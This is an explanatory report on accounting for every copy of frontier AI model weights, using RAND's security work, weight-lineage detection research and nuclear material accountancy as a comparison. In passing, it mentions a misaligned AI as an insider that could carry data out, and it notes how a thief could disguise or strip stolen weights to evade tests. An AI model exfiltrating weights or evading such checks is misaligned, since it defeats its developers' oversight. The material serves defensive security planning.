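# Accounting for every copy of frontier model weights inside an organization

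## What are model weights, and why would a lab account for every copy?

An AI language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. There can be trillions of them, according to security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model is good at predicting text and then at carrying out tasks, and the finished list holds what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

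AI companies, usually called labs, consider the weights of their best models to be among their most valuable files, and they keep many copies of them. Nuclear plants have a loosely similar problem with plutonium and uranium. They keep continuous records of the material, and inspectors check those records against what is physically there. Whether a lab could do the same for its weights is an open question, and few people have written about it directly.

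The worry is mainly about frontier models, which *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. The paper leaves out models that a developer has already published for anyone to download, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### How large the files are, and why a theft is final

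The size of a weight file is roughly the number of weights times the space each one takes. The leading closed labs do not disclose the sizes of their models, but published models give an idea of the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits.

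Developers often store weights at lower precision, so file size is a poor guide to how many weights a model has. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a log of new releases. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) gave the download size of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, which also has 2.8 trillion weights, as 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Two months later, Willison (2026) noted exactly the same size for Hy4 Preview, a Tencent model with only 770 billion weights.

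According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file needs only two more things to use the model. One is the computing power to run it, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the architecture, the design that determines how the numbers fit together, which a thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. Training the same model from scratch costs far more. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now.

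When customers use a model over the internet, the lab can filter their requests, log them and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. The thief can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to weaken any refusal behavior the lab trained into it.

The lab also can't take the file back. After a break-in it can change its passwords, but it can't delete a copy on somebody else's disk, or the copies made from that one. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two (Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral). Those leaks were public, but SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original, so the owner may never find out.

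### One model from training to retirement

RAND considers five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service, and installation at another organization. Each setting produces copies, and so does retiring the model.

Labs rarely disclose how many copies training creates. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception, covering almost the whole development history of a family of six models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team released 68 checkpoints of the largest model, which has 379 billion weights and takes up 758 gigabytes. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training, often with extra data needed to resume training. If each checkpoint is as large as the final weights, the 68 take up about 52 terabytes. The whole family has 380 checkpoints from 58 training runs. The team probably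 saved more during development, since training runs save their state regularly in case a machine fails.

Some of these files were made by combining existing weights rather than by training. Before the middle phase of training, the team averaged the last few checkpoints into a new one. Later it trained five specialist versions of the largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged them into a single model. The merge took a few minutes, and a record that listed only training runs would omit the resulting model.

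The specialists came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favor what worked. This method also creates short-lived copies of the weights. One group of chips trains the model while another runs it to generate attempts, and the second group must receive the new weights after each update. In the system that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the second group is two to three times as large as the first and holds full copies of the model. The training chips send new weights directly to every chip in that group, without passing them through remote storage. According to *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on training a model with a trillion weights, older systems shared checkpoints through a common file system and took tens of minutes per update, while the report's newer system takes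 less than a second. A search of the lab's disks would not find these short-lived copies.

Research comes next, and it is probably where a lab most easily loses track of copies. Researchers fine-tune a trained model, examine its internals, compare versions, and make local copies. RAND warns of forgotten training checkpoints and of copies that were meant to be temporary.

Internal use means that the lab's own staff and software run the model. Some models may never go beyond internal use. Anthropic's 2025 promise about keeping old weights covered models in "significant internal use" separately from publicly released models.

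Serving a model to the public creates still more copies, as do backups. One running copy cannot handle the traffic of a popular model, so the provider runs many replicas, each loaded with the full weights. It may also serve compressed versions, which store each number with fewer bits to run faster and at lower cost. The K2 Team published 23 compressed builds of its six models.

A lab may also place a copy of its weights with another organization. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Joshua Keating reported for Vox in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights in locked metal briefcases; van der Weij reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong. Once a copy is on another organization's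 classified network, the lab presumably has to rely on that organization to report what happens to it.

Retiring a model at Anthropic does not bring the number of copies down to zero. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full deprecation process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic will therefore have to keep track of some copies for decades, if it lasts that long, including after the people who made them have left.

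### Why RAND singles out weights

Weights are only one of the things a lab would hate to lose, but RAND gives two main reasons for concentrating on them. The first is that weights are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into the model. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need any of the inputs required to rebuild them.

The second reason is that protecting weights looks feasible, unlike protecting the architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public sources. Weights are too large to memorize, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file because they can query it through an interface that does not expose the weights. RAND also expected frontier models to keep growing, which would make unauthorized copying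 easier to notice or prevent. Compression weakens that part of the argument, since going from 16 bits per weight to four cuts a file to a quarter of its size.

Weights are much easier to inventory than what RAND researchers call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes these insights as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of the most important could be explained in a phone call. Because people carry some of these insights in their heads, no one could list every place they exist. Weights, by contrast, are discrete files that a lab can bring together on a limited number of guarded machines. RAND's 2024 work treats this centralization as a prerequisite for many other forms of security.

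There are two objections to this. First, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are worth more to a rival than any single model, because they improve every model the rival builds afterwards. A perfect account of weights would not protect those insights. Second, although a lab can centralize its weights, much of its ordinary work spreads them out, as the stages above suggest, so somebody has to keep checking that they are actually centralized.

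### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Access control determines who may access a copy. It includes passwords, hardware keys, and rules requiring two people to approve a sensitive action. Its obvious weakness is insiders, meaning people or AI systems with legitimate access to the organization's systems who misuse that access or cause a leak by mistake. The definition includes AI systems because labs now give them access to internal systems. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted discussed threats including a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) carrying data out.

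Exfiltration prevention tries to stop data from leaving. Its most distinctive tool for weights is the output-rate limit, which caps how fast data can leave the lab's weight storage. If the cap is low enough, removing several terabytes takes so long that somebody should notice.

A lab uses integrity checking to find out whether a copy has been altered. It usually computes a hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compares it with the value on record.

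Accounting for model weights means knowing how many copies exist, where each one is, and who is responsible for it. The lab keeps a ledger of all known copies and regularly compares it with what it finds in storage.

Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint to a shared server for a two-week experiment, then moves to another project and forgets about it. The main weight store still has excellent access control, but half the company can access the shared server. The output-rate limit applies only to data leaving the main store. An integrity check, if anyone ran one, would show that the forgotten copy is unaltered. All three controls are working as designed, and the model is still exposed. Similar lapses happen with other sensitive data. RAND mentions that attackers exploited backups of Uber's user databases, which were in a less secure environment outside its main systems.

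Accounting checks whether the other three cover every copy. When a lab says truthfully that it encrypts every copy and logs every access, "every copy" can only mean every copy that its security team knows about, and without a count nobody can tell how many the team has missed. Accounting by itself does not block a theft. It may not even detect one, because a thief who copies a file leaves the lab with as many copies as before.

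A ledger is worth having only if people can rely on it, so it must be complete, current, and checkable by someone who does not trust its keeper. A complete ledger includes forgotten checkpoints and merged models that no training run produced. Keeping it current is hard because some copies last only until the next training update replaces them, and a lab will have to decide which of those to record. The ledger must also be checkable when the people keeping it may have something to hide. A regulator would need a way to catch a lab that deliberately left out a copy, and the lab's own managers would need a way to catch an administrator who copied a file and then deleted the record of it.

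## What counts as a copy?

A lab has to decide what one copy is before it can count its copies. This is hard because people at the lab split weights into pieces, compress them, train them further and mix them with other weights, and the result is usually still worth stealing.

There seems to be no agreed unit for counting copies. A reasonable one is a complete set of weights in one place, with one person responsible for it. Each copy would have a ledger entry that points to a record of its version (the final 16-bit weights, say, or a 4-bit build of them), and each version record would name the version or versions it came from. The lab could then look up where a model's copies are and what staff have made from the model.

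### Which forms of the weights need an entry

An exact duplicate needs its own entry, even though it gives the lab nothing new, because it is one more place from which someone could steal the model.

Large models rarely sit in a single file. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a training checkpoint as many different objects spread over many files, or shards, which many chips write at once. Giving every shard its own entry would make the ledger unwieldy, since 200 checkpoints of 1,000 shards each would need 200,000 entries. It is better to list the shards, with their hashes, under the entry for the whole copy. If someone moves a shard elsewhere on its own, that shard should get its own entry, because a thief could take a model one shard at a time.

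A replica loaded in the memory of the specialized chips that run the model is complete and usable, but it disappears when the machine loses power. Replicas of a popular model start and stop all day as traffic changes, so one entry for each serving cluster, with the version and current number of replicas, is probably enough. Training clusters need the same kind of entry. *TierCheck* (2026) explains that large training jobs often run several replicas side by side on different data, and only some setups split the weights among those replicas.

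Backups need entries because they last for years and are often stored somewhere less secure. Snapshots are harder to track because a storage system takes them automatically to preserve the state of a disk at a given moment. A file that a researcher deletes on Tuesday may survive in Monday's snapshot. If it does, and the lab closes the ledger entry on Tuesday, the lab has an unregistered copy. Caches are copies that serving machines keep on local disks to restart quickly. The entry for the cluster can cover them, provided somebody checks that the machines clear them.

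An encrypted copy of the weights needs an entry even if its key is stored elsewhere, because a thief could steal the file now and the key later. The entry should identify the key. The lab can treat the file as destroyed once it has destroyed every copy of that key, but this requires tracking keys as carefully as it tracks weights.

Training checkpoints usually hold more than weights. The optimizer, the software that sets how far each weight moves during training, also stores extra numbers about each weight's recent history. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that training can become erratic if it resumes without them. A checkpoint with this optimizer state should have an entry, since a thief could use it to continue the training as well as run the model. It is several times larger than the weights alone, but its size gives little protection because an intruder with time to work inside the lab's systems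 can remove the extra numbers before stealing the weights.

A quantized (compressed) version needs an entry in the inventory because it is the easiest form to steal and usually performs nearly as well as the original. A fine-tuned version needs one because it retains almost everything the original learned.

Adapters are a borderline case. An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that modifies a base model without changing the base's own weights, and it does nothing by itself. It should still have a brief entry that names its base, because anyone who had stolen the base could combine the two to get a full fine-tuned model.

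The entry for a merged model should list every parent. If a developer prunes a model by removing layers or other parts, the pruned model also needs an entry, at least until the lab decides it is too weak to matter.

A developer trains a distilled model only on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. The distilled model contains none of the teacher's weights, so the lab should not list it as a copy of the teacher. It may still have much of the teacher's ability, though, and the lab may need to register it as a new model.

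### The arithmetic for a trillion weights

A model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors and often keep some weights at higher precision.

For a checkpoint with optimizer state, *TierCheck* gives the standard calculation. The weights take two bytes each. The widely used optimizer Adam also needs a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight (four bytes) and two running averages (four bytes each):

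2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight

At 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the trillion-weight model takes up 14 terabytes, seven times the size of the 16-bit weights. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 terabytes for a checkpoint of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, close to the 2.45 terabytes expected at 14 bytes each. Muon, another optimizer, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two, according to *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025), so if the rest stayed the same, a checkpoint of the trillion-weight model would need 10 bytes per weight, or 10 terabytes.

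The number of copies is harder to estimate, and the only useful data is for checkpoints. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, a survey by the storage vendor VAST Data, covered more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs, or over 2,100 per run. The table assumes that a lab kept about a tenth of that per-run number. All the other counts are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a heavily used model and not to describe any real lab.

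| What the lab holds | Assumed copies | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final 16-bit weights: one master, two backups, one at each of ten serving sites | 13 | 2 TB | 26 TB |
| Training checkpoints with optimizer state | 200 | 14 TB | 2,800 TB |
| 4-bit version, one at each serving site | 10 | 0.5 TB | 5 TB |
| Full fine-tuned versions | 100 | 2 TB | 200 TB |
| Adapters | 500 | 1 GB | 0.5 TB |
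| 4-bit replicas in accelerator memory | 1,000 | 0.5 TB | 500 TB |
| All of the above | 1,823 | | about 3,530 TB |

The lab has 13 copies under a narrow definition, which counts only stored files identical to the final weights, and 1,823 under a broad one, which counts everything made from the training run. Two labs with the same files could therefore report these two different numbers. Temporary replicas make up more than half of the broad count, while checkpoints make up about four-fifths of the bytes. A lab that kept 2,000 checkpoints would need 28,000 terabytes to store them.

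### What a hash can match

Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, because with a modern hash function the chance that two different files share a hash is negligible. The comparison requires no judgment, and the ledger can store the hash without storing any of the weights.

A file's hash depends on its bytes, and the same model can be stored as many different sequences of bytes. Rounding the weights to four bits changes the file completely. So does encryption, and encrypting one file with two different keys produces two unrelated hashes. Even saving the same weights in 64 shards instead of 128 creates new files with new hashes. A lab could get around repackaging by converting each block of weights to a standard form and hashing it separately, but one more training step would change those hashes too. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists hashes among the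 methods that break after any change to the weights.

Hashes also don't show how similar two files are. Changing one bit in a copy of the model gives it a hash as different from the original's as the hash of an unrelated file.

### How to recognize a derivative

Since 2025, researchers have developed much better ways to tell from the weights whether one model derives from another. Most of this work is about public models, where developers sometimes pass off somebody else's model as their own, but a lab that finds an unlabeled file on its servers has a similar problem.

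The methods work because training starts from random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with weights that don't match, even if they are trained on the same data. Fine-tuning, however, usually changes each weight only slightly. Because models have billions of weights, it is practically impossible for two unrelated models to match by chance.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's behavior. Shuffling one of two related models does make them less alike, because it breaks the match between, for example, the fifth unit in one and the fifth unit in the other. Unrelated models have no such match, so shuffling doesn't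 make them any less alike. The test shuffles one model, say, 99 times and measures its similarity to the other model each time. If the original is more similar to the other model than all 99 shuffled versions are, the p-value, meaning the probability of a result at least that strong for unrelated models, is 1 in 100. A faster variant pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models.

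Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design, and the tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Meta's Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. The faster tests still gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent when comparing it with Llama 2. Among larger models, the researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, which leaked from Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

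A thief can defeat these tests by shuffling the hidden units before anyone runs them. The same researchers built a more robust test that pairs up the units twice, each time using a different set of connections. Any shuffle that leaves the model working should move both sets in the same way, so the two pairings still agree. This test has no exact mathematical guarantee, but it still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had kept when pruning it to make a smaller model.

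Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from a different part of the model, the table that holds a row of numbers for each token. They calculate the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's, and then find the reordering of columns that comes closest to that rotation. A score *c* measures how close it is. A perfect match scores *n*, the number of columns. For unrelated models, the probability of scoring *c* or higher is at most about

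*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

where *n*! (the product of all whole numbers up to *n*) allows for the number of possible reorderings. In one experiment they took a small model with 896 columns, threw away its token table and trained a new one with a different vocabulary. With 896 columns, *c* has to pass roughly 102 before the formula gives a probability below 1. After 1.6 billion tokens of training *c* was 94.5, so there was no evidence of a link. After 3.3 billion it was about 180, and the p-value had fallen to 10^−4750. The new table had taken on much of the structure of the old one.

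Random noise doesn't hide the relationship either. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as strong as the original numbers to the token tables of two models, the models did little better than guessing on a standard exam, but the match stayed above 99% of the maximum. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that the method had perfect accuracy on LeaFBench, a benchmark for such methods that includes 149 model variants.

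Zhang and Goldstein's method treats two models as related if they began from the same random numbers, even if they trained on different data. This limitation matters more inside a lab than outside, because researchers sometimes reuse a starting point to make experiments comparable, and the method would group all those runs into one family.

### Sampling, merges and close relatives

Reading terabytes for every comparison would be slow. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It chooses positions by each block's role, layer and size, so it compares the same positions in any two models of the same shape. The tool combines four kinds of evidence, the main one being how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. Another is the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, which is close to 1 when two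 lists of numbers follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit version of a Mistral model had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its 16-bit parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape, whereas a hash would have shown only that both pairs differ.

The tool can sort files into exact copies, quantized copies, fine-tuned versions and likely merges, among other classes. It made no errors about parentage on 13 models with known parents and 107 unrelated pairs, which is encouraging, though the test was small. It was less reliable at identifying the type of relationship. It classified one fine-tuned model as a quantized copy because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little. That mistake would matter little in a ledger, since both types need an entry under the same parent.

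The tool's handling of merges may be its most useful feature for a ledger. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents, so the sampled numbers follow the same average and can be used to solve for the proportions. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, although the evidence fell below its threshold for declaring the model a merge. The tool also needs a list of candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it a model's more distant ancestors but left out the immediate parent, it assigned 44% to a grandparent. A lab would draw its candidates from the ledger, so an unregistered parent could lead to a wrong family history for everything made from it.

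Thakur and Khoury's method works better on deliberately disguised weights. In each block of the model, they multiply the matrices that lead into and out of the hidden units, which cancels the effect of shuffling or rescaling those units. They then subtract a pattern that all trained models of this kind share and compare what is left. In tests on small models, every fine-tuned, pruned or quantized descendant scored higher than every independent or distilled model, and disguising the weights did not change the scores. The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so it can't assess a descendant with layers removed.

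A lab's own models may be harder to tell apart than models from different companies, because they share designs, data and training methods. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared over 110 pairs of models and found that different sizes within one series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, have similar patterns of weight strength from layer to layer. A moderately high score on a measure like theirs may therefore reflect similar design and training rather than shared weights. However, when Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different random starts, their tests gave no false positives.

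### Where lineage tests fail

Some merged models contain too little of a parent model to detect. *SELF* (2025) correctly classified 99.6% of cases in a test on 65 models, but missed a merge that contained only a small share of TinyLlama. The other methods in the comparison missed it too.

Many methods are less reliable when a model's shape has changed. *FNF* (2026) points out that a developer can add layers to a model or widen it, then train it further, and that most existing comparisons overlook such cases. Developers built SOLAR-10.7B, for example, by stacking layers from a 32-layer Mistral model into a 48-layer one. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match and noted that the layer counts differed. Zhang and Goldstein's method recovered the exact construction, the first 24 layers followed by the last 24. A lab would do well to run more than one test.

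Another approach is to run both models and compare their internal activity, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *AttnDiff*. With 60 pairs of test prompts, related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. But someone has to load and run each suspect file, which takes a lot of hardware for a trillion-weight model.

None of the tests that compare weights can show which of two related models came first, and Zhu and colleagues' tests can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. The lab needs its training records to work out how the models are related. Most of the evidence for these tests comes from models far smaller than today's frontier models, although Zhang and Goldstein correctly linked DeepSeek-V3.1 to its predecessor.

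Distillation leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights if the student started from weights of its own, so researchers look at its behavior instead. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more probability the student assigns to a suspected teacher's answers than an earlier version of the student did. This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students in a controlled test. Simple likelihood scores that didn't use the earlier version often pointed to the wrong teacher. The method assumes a single teacher, but developers may use several.

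A lab can also prepare by building a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text its model produces. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), student models trained on 40,000 outputs from a watermarked model learned the pattern. The detector flagged about 80% of their texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked model.

### Three rules for what gets an entry

The simplest rule is that a file needs an entry if its bytes match a registered file. This rule is easy to apply and almost never includes a file it shouldn't, apart from duplicates of models that no longer need guarding. Its omissions are far more serious. In the trillion-weight example, it would cover the 13 copies of the final weights but miss the 4-bit version, which is easier to steal. It would also miss every checkpoint and fine-tuned version until somebody registered each one separately.

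Descent from a registered model is a much better test of what a thief could use, but applied literally it covers too much. Every checkpoint descends from the random numbers at the start of training, which nobody needs to guard. A heavily pruned model might be too weak to matter and still require an entry. If the lab built its model on a public one, everyone else's versions of that public model count as related too. The rule also leaves out distilled models, however capable, and any model whose original training run the lab never registered.

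A rule based on dangerous capability would fix some of this, because it would include a capable distilled model and exclude the harmless leftovers. It is also closest to the purpose of RAND's work, which covers only models whose weights are critical to secure and gives danger to public safety as one reason to secure them. But RAND called the assessment of such dangers a nascent field in 2024, and a file's danger can depend on what someone does with it next. Tests might find no dangerous ability in a checkpoint from halfway through training, but a thief with enough computing power could finish the training. The rule would also exclude a shard or an adapter, because neither can do anything by itself, and it would include powerful public models that staff had downloaded, which don't need guarding.

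For most labs, descent is probably the best default, because training records usually establish it and lineage tests can check it. Hashes can then confirm which version each copy holds, and capability tests can help the lab decide how closely to guard each version and when to stop tracking it. Distilled models need a separate rule. A lab that trains a model on the outputs of a registered one should register the new model too, unless tests show that it is too weak to matter. In the example, the ledger would have 833 entries, counting the replicas at each of the ten serving sites as one entry.

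## How does nuclear material accountancy work?

Nuclear plants have kept ledgers of their plutonium and uranium for decades, a practice called nuclear material accountancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world and carried out its first inspection in 1962. Its *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the method's terms. The agency applied its checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, although in five states with nuclear weapons they covered only selected facilities.

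### Who keeps the accounts and who checks them

The company or agency that runs the plant, called the operator, measures the material, records each movement and periodically takes inventory. A national authority checks the operator's work and reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). (In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees civilian plants.) IAEA inspectors compare those reports with the plant's own records and take some measurements themselves.

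An operator mostly worries about employees stealing material, while the IAEA's job is to detect governments diverting it to weapons, perhaps with the operator's help. Its inspectors therefore can't take the government's or the operator's figures on trust. Lyman (2005) points out in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the agency has no formal authority over theft by insiders. But accounts good enough to expose diversion by an operator would also help operators detect theft by their employees.

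National systems vary a lot. *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014) found that many national authorities only confirmed once a year that operators were following the rules, and that others kept summary totals rather than detailed records.

### The balance equation

The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, might have one area for receiving and dissolving the fuel, another for the chemical separation and another for storing the product. Having more areas would help show where a loss happened, but each area needs its own reports. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, by the US Office of Technology Assessment,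 reports that by 1995 safeguards experts had turned from adding areas to collecting more data from inside the process.

Staff measure nuclear material at key measurement points, such as the tank where dissolved fuel first arrives. They record each batch's identity, weight and composition. They also keep supporting papers, including shipping documents and laboratory results, so that an inspector can trace a ledger entry back to the original measurement. If they correct an entry, they must record which entry the correction changes.

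Adding up these records gives the book inventory, which is the amount that should be in the area. To find out what is actually there, the operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year at a large plant. Staff clean out the equipment as far as they can, measure everything and try to explain any anomalies. This takes about a week at a large plant, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

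The difference between the two inventories is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If staff find 518 kg, the MUF is 2 kg, an apparent loss. A negative MUF would be an apparent gain. The receipts in the equation include any other increase, such as plutonium that a reactor produces, and the shipments include any other decrease, such as measured waste or radioactive decay. This year's closing inventory becomes next year's opening inventory, so an error in it affects both years.

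### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Some facilities keep nuclear material in separate, intact objects. A store for reactor fuel, for example, holds fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), and staff can count them, read their identification numbers and check that nobody has opened them. The material unaccounted for (MUF) there should be exactly zero. If it isn't, either the records contain a mistake or an assembly is missing, and the operator has to find out which.

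Powders and liquids are much harder to account for. When a reprocessing plant chops up fuel assemblies and dissolves them in acid, there is nothing left to count until the plutonium goes into containers at the end of the process. In between, the solution changes concentration and chemical form many times behind thick shielding, so staff have to estimate the amount of plutonium from volumes, samples and radiation readings. Some of the plutonium, called holdup, sticks to the insides of pipes and equipment, and some ends up in scrap and waste.

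Inspectors therefore expect a bulk plant to have some MUF even if nobody has taken anything. The IAEA's glossary lists the expected error in a material balance, as a percentage of the material, for different kinds of plant. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for extracting plutonium from used fuel, 4% for separate stores of scrap and 25% for waste. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience, so they describe what a normal plant can achieve rather than what the best modern instruments can.

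### Seals and cameras between inventories

Remeasuring everything at each inspection would be slow, so inspectors try to keep earlier measurements valid. They can seal a container after measuring it. A passive seal is typically a numbered device with unique markings on a loop of wire or optical fiber. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors the loop and logs each opening and closing, with cryptography to protect the data. The inspector also has to examine the container, because a thief could cut through its wall without disturbing the seal.

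Cameras record activity while inspectors are away, and radiation monitors at doorways detect passing material. The IAEA calls these measures containment and surveillance. If they show that nobody has touched a container since the last inspection, inspectors have less need to measure it again. A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, so inspectors have to measure the contents to find out. When a seal is intact, they still rely on the accuracy of the measurement made before it was applied.

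These tools work best on stored items and at the two ends of a reprocessing plant. They can't cover much of the middle, where the accounting is also least precise and where Kuperman and colleagues describe countless pipes, valves, pumps and tanks.

### How much missing material matters, and how soon

The IAEA measures losses against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which it can't rule out that someone could make one bomb. This amount includes material that would be lost in making the bomb. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share that is uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched when that share is 20% or more.

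A detection goal also needs a deadline. The table gives the IAEA's estimates of how long it would take to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and the deadlines Lyman reports for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
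| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | same as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A yearly inventory is far too slow for plutonium, so the IAEA also inspects between inventories. Even the one-month goal is longer than a well-prepared thief would need, since the estimates assume that the necessary workshops already exist. The agency may relax the deadlines in countries where it has concluded there are no secret nuclear activities.

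Some critics consider the quantities too large as well. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. By these estimates, a builder with low technical skill would need 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, and one with high skill would need 3 kg.

### When does a discrepancy become an alarm?

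Two measurements of the same drum rarely agree exactly, so MUF varies even when nothing is missing. Its standard error, written σ(MUF), describes how much it typically varies. If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent,

σ(MUF) = √(σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing))

In the earlier example, a standard error of 2 kg in each term would give the MUF a standard error of 4 kg, so an apparent loss of 2 kg would be unremarkable.

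Random errors partly cancel out over many measurements, but systematic errors don't. If a scale reads 1% low all year, weighing everything twice on it won't help, and the total error grows with the amount of material.

The inspector sets an alarm threshold, often at two or three standard errors from zero. A lower threshold catches smaller losses but causes more false alarms. A panel of outside experts that advises the IAEA recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate below 5%.

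The classic example is Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project there, gave the figures in a 2009 report that Kuperman and colleagues quote. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A standard error of 1% is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold for an apparent loss has to be 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. But a real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the MUF below the threshold as above it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors:

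(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses:

| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The yearly balance is nearly useless for detecting the theft of one bomb's worth of material, because such a theft barely raises the chance of an alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes theft even harder to detect. At a rate of 1%, which the IAEA's glossary gives as typical, the loss would have to reach about 318 kg for a 95% chance of detection.

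Lyman argues for accepting more false alarms, as people have done at airports since the September 11 attacks. Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, later warned that alarms interrupt work, and that operators who hear too many may ignore them or switch the system off.

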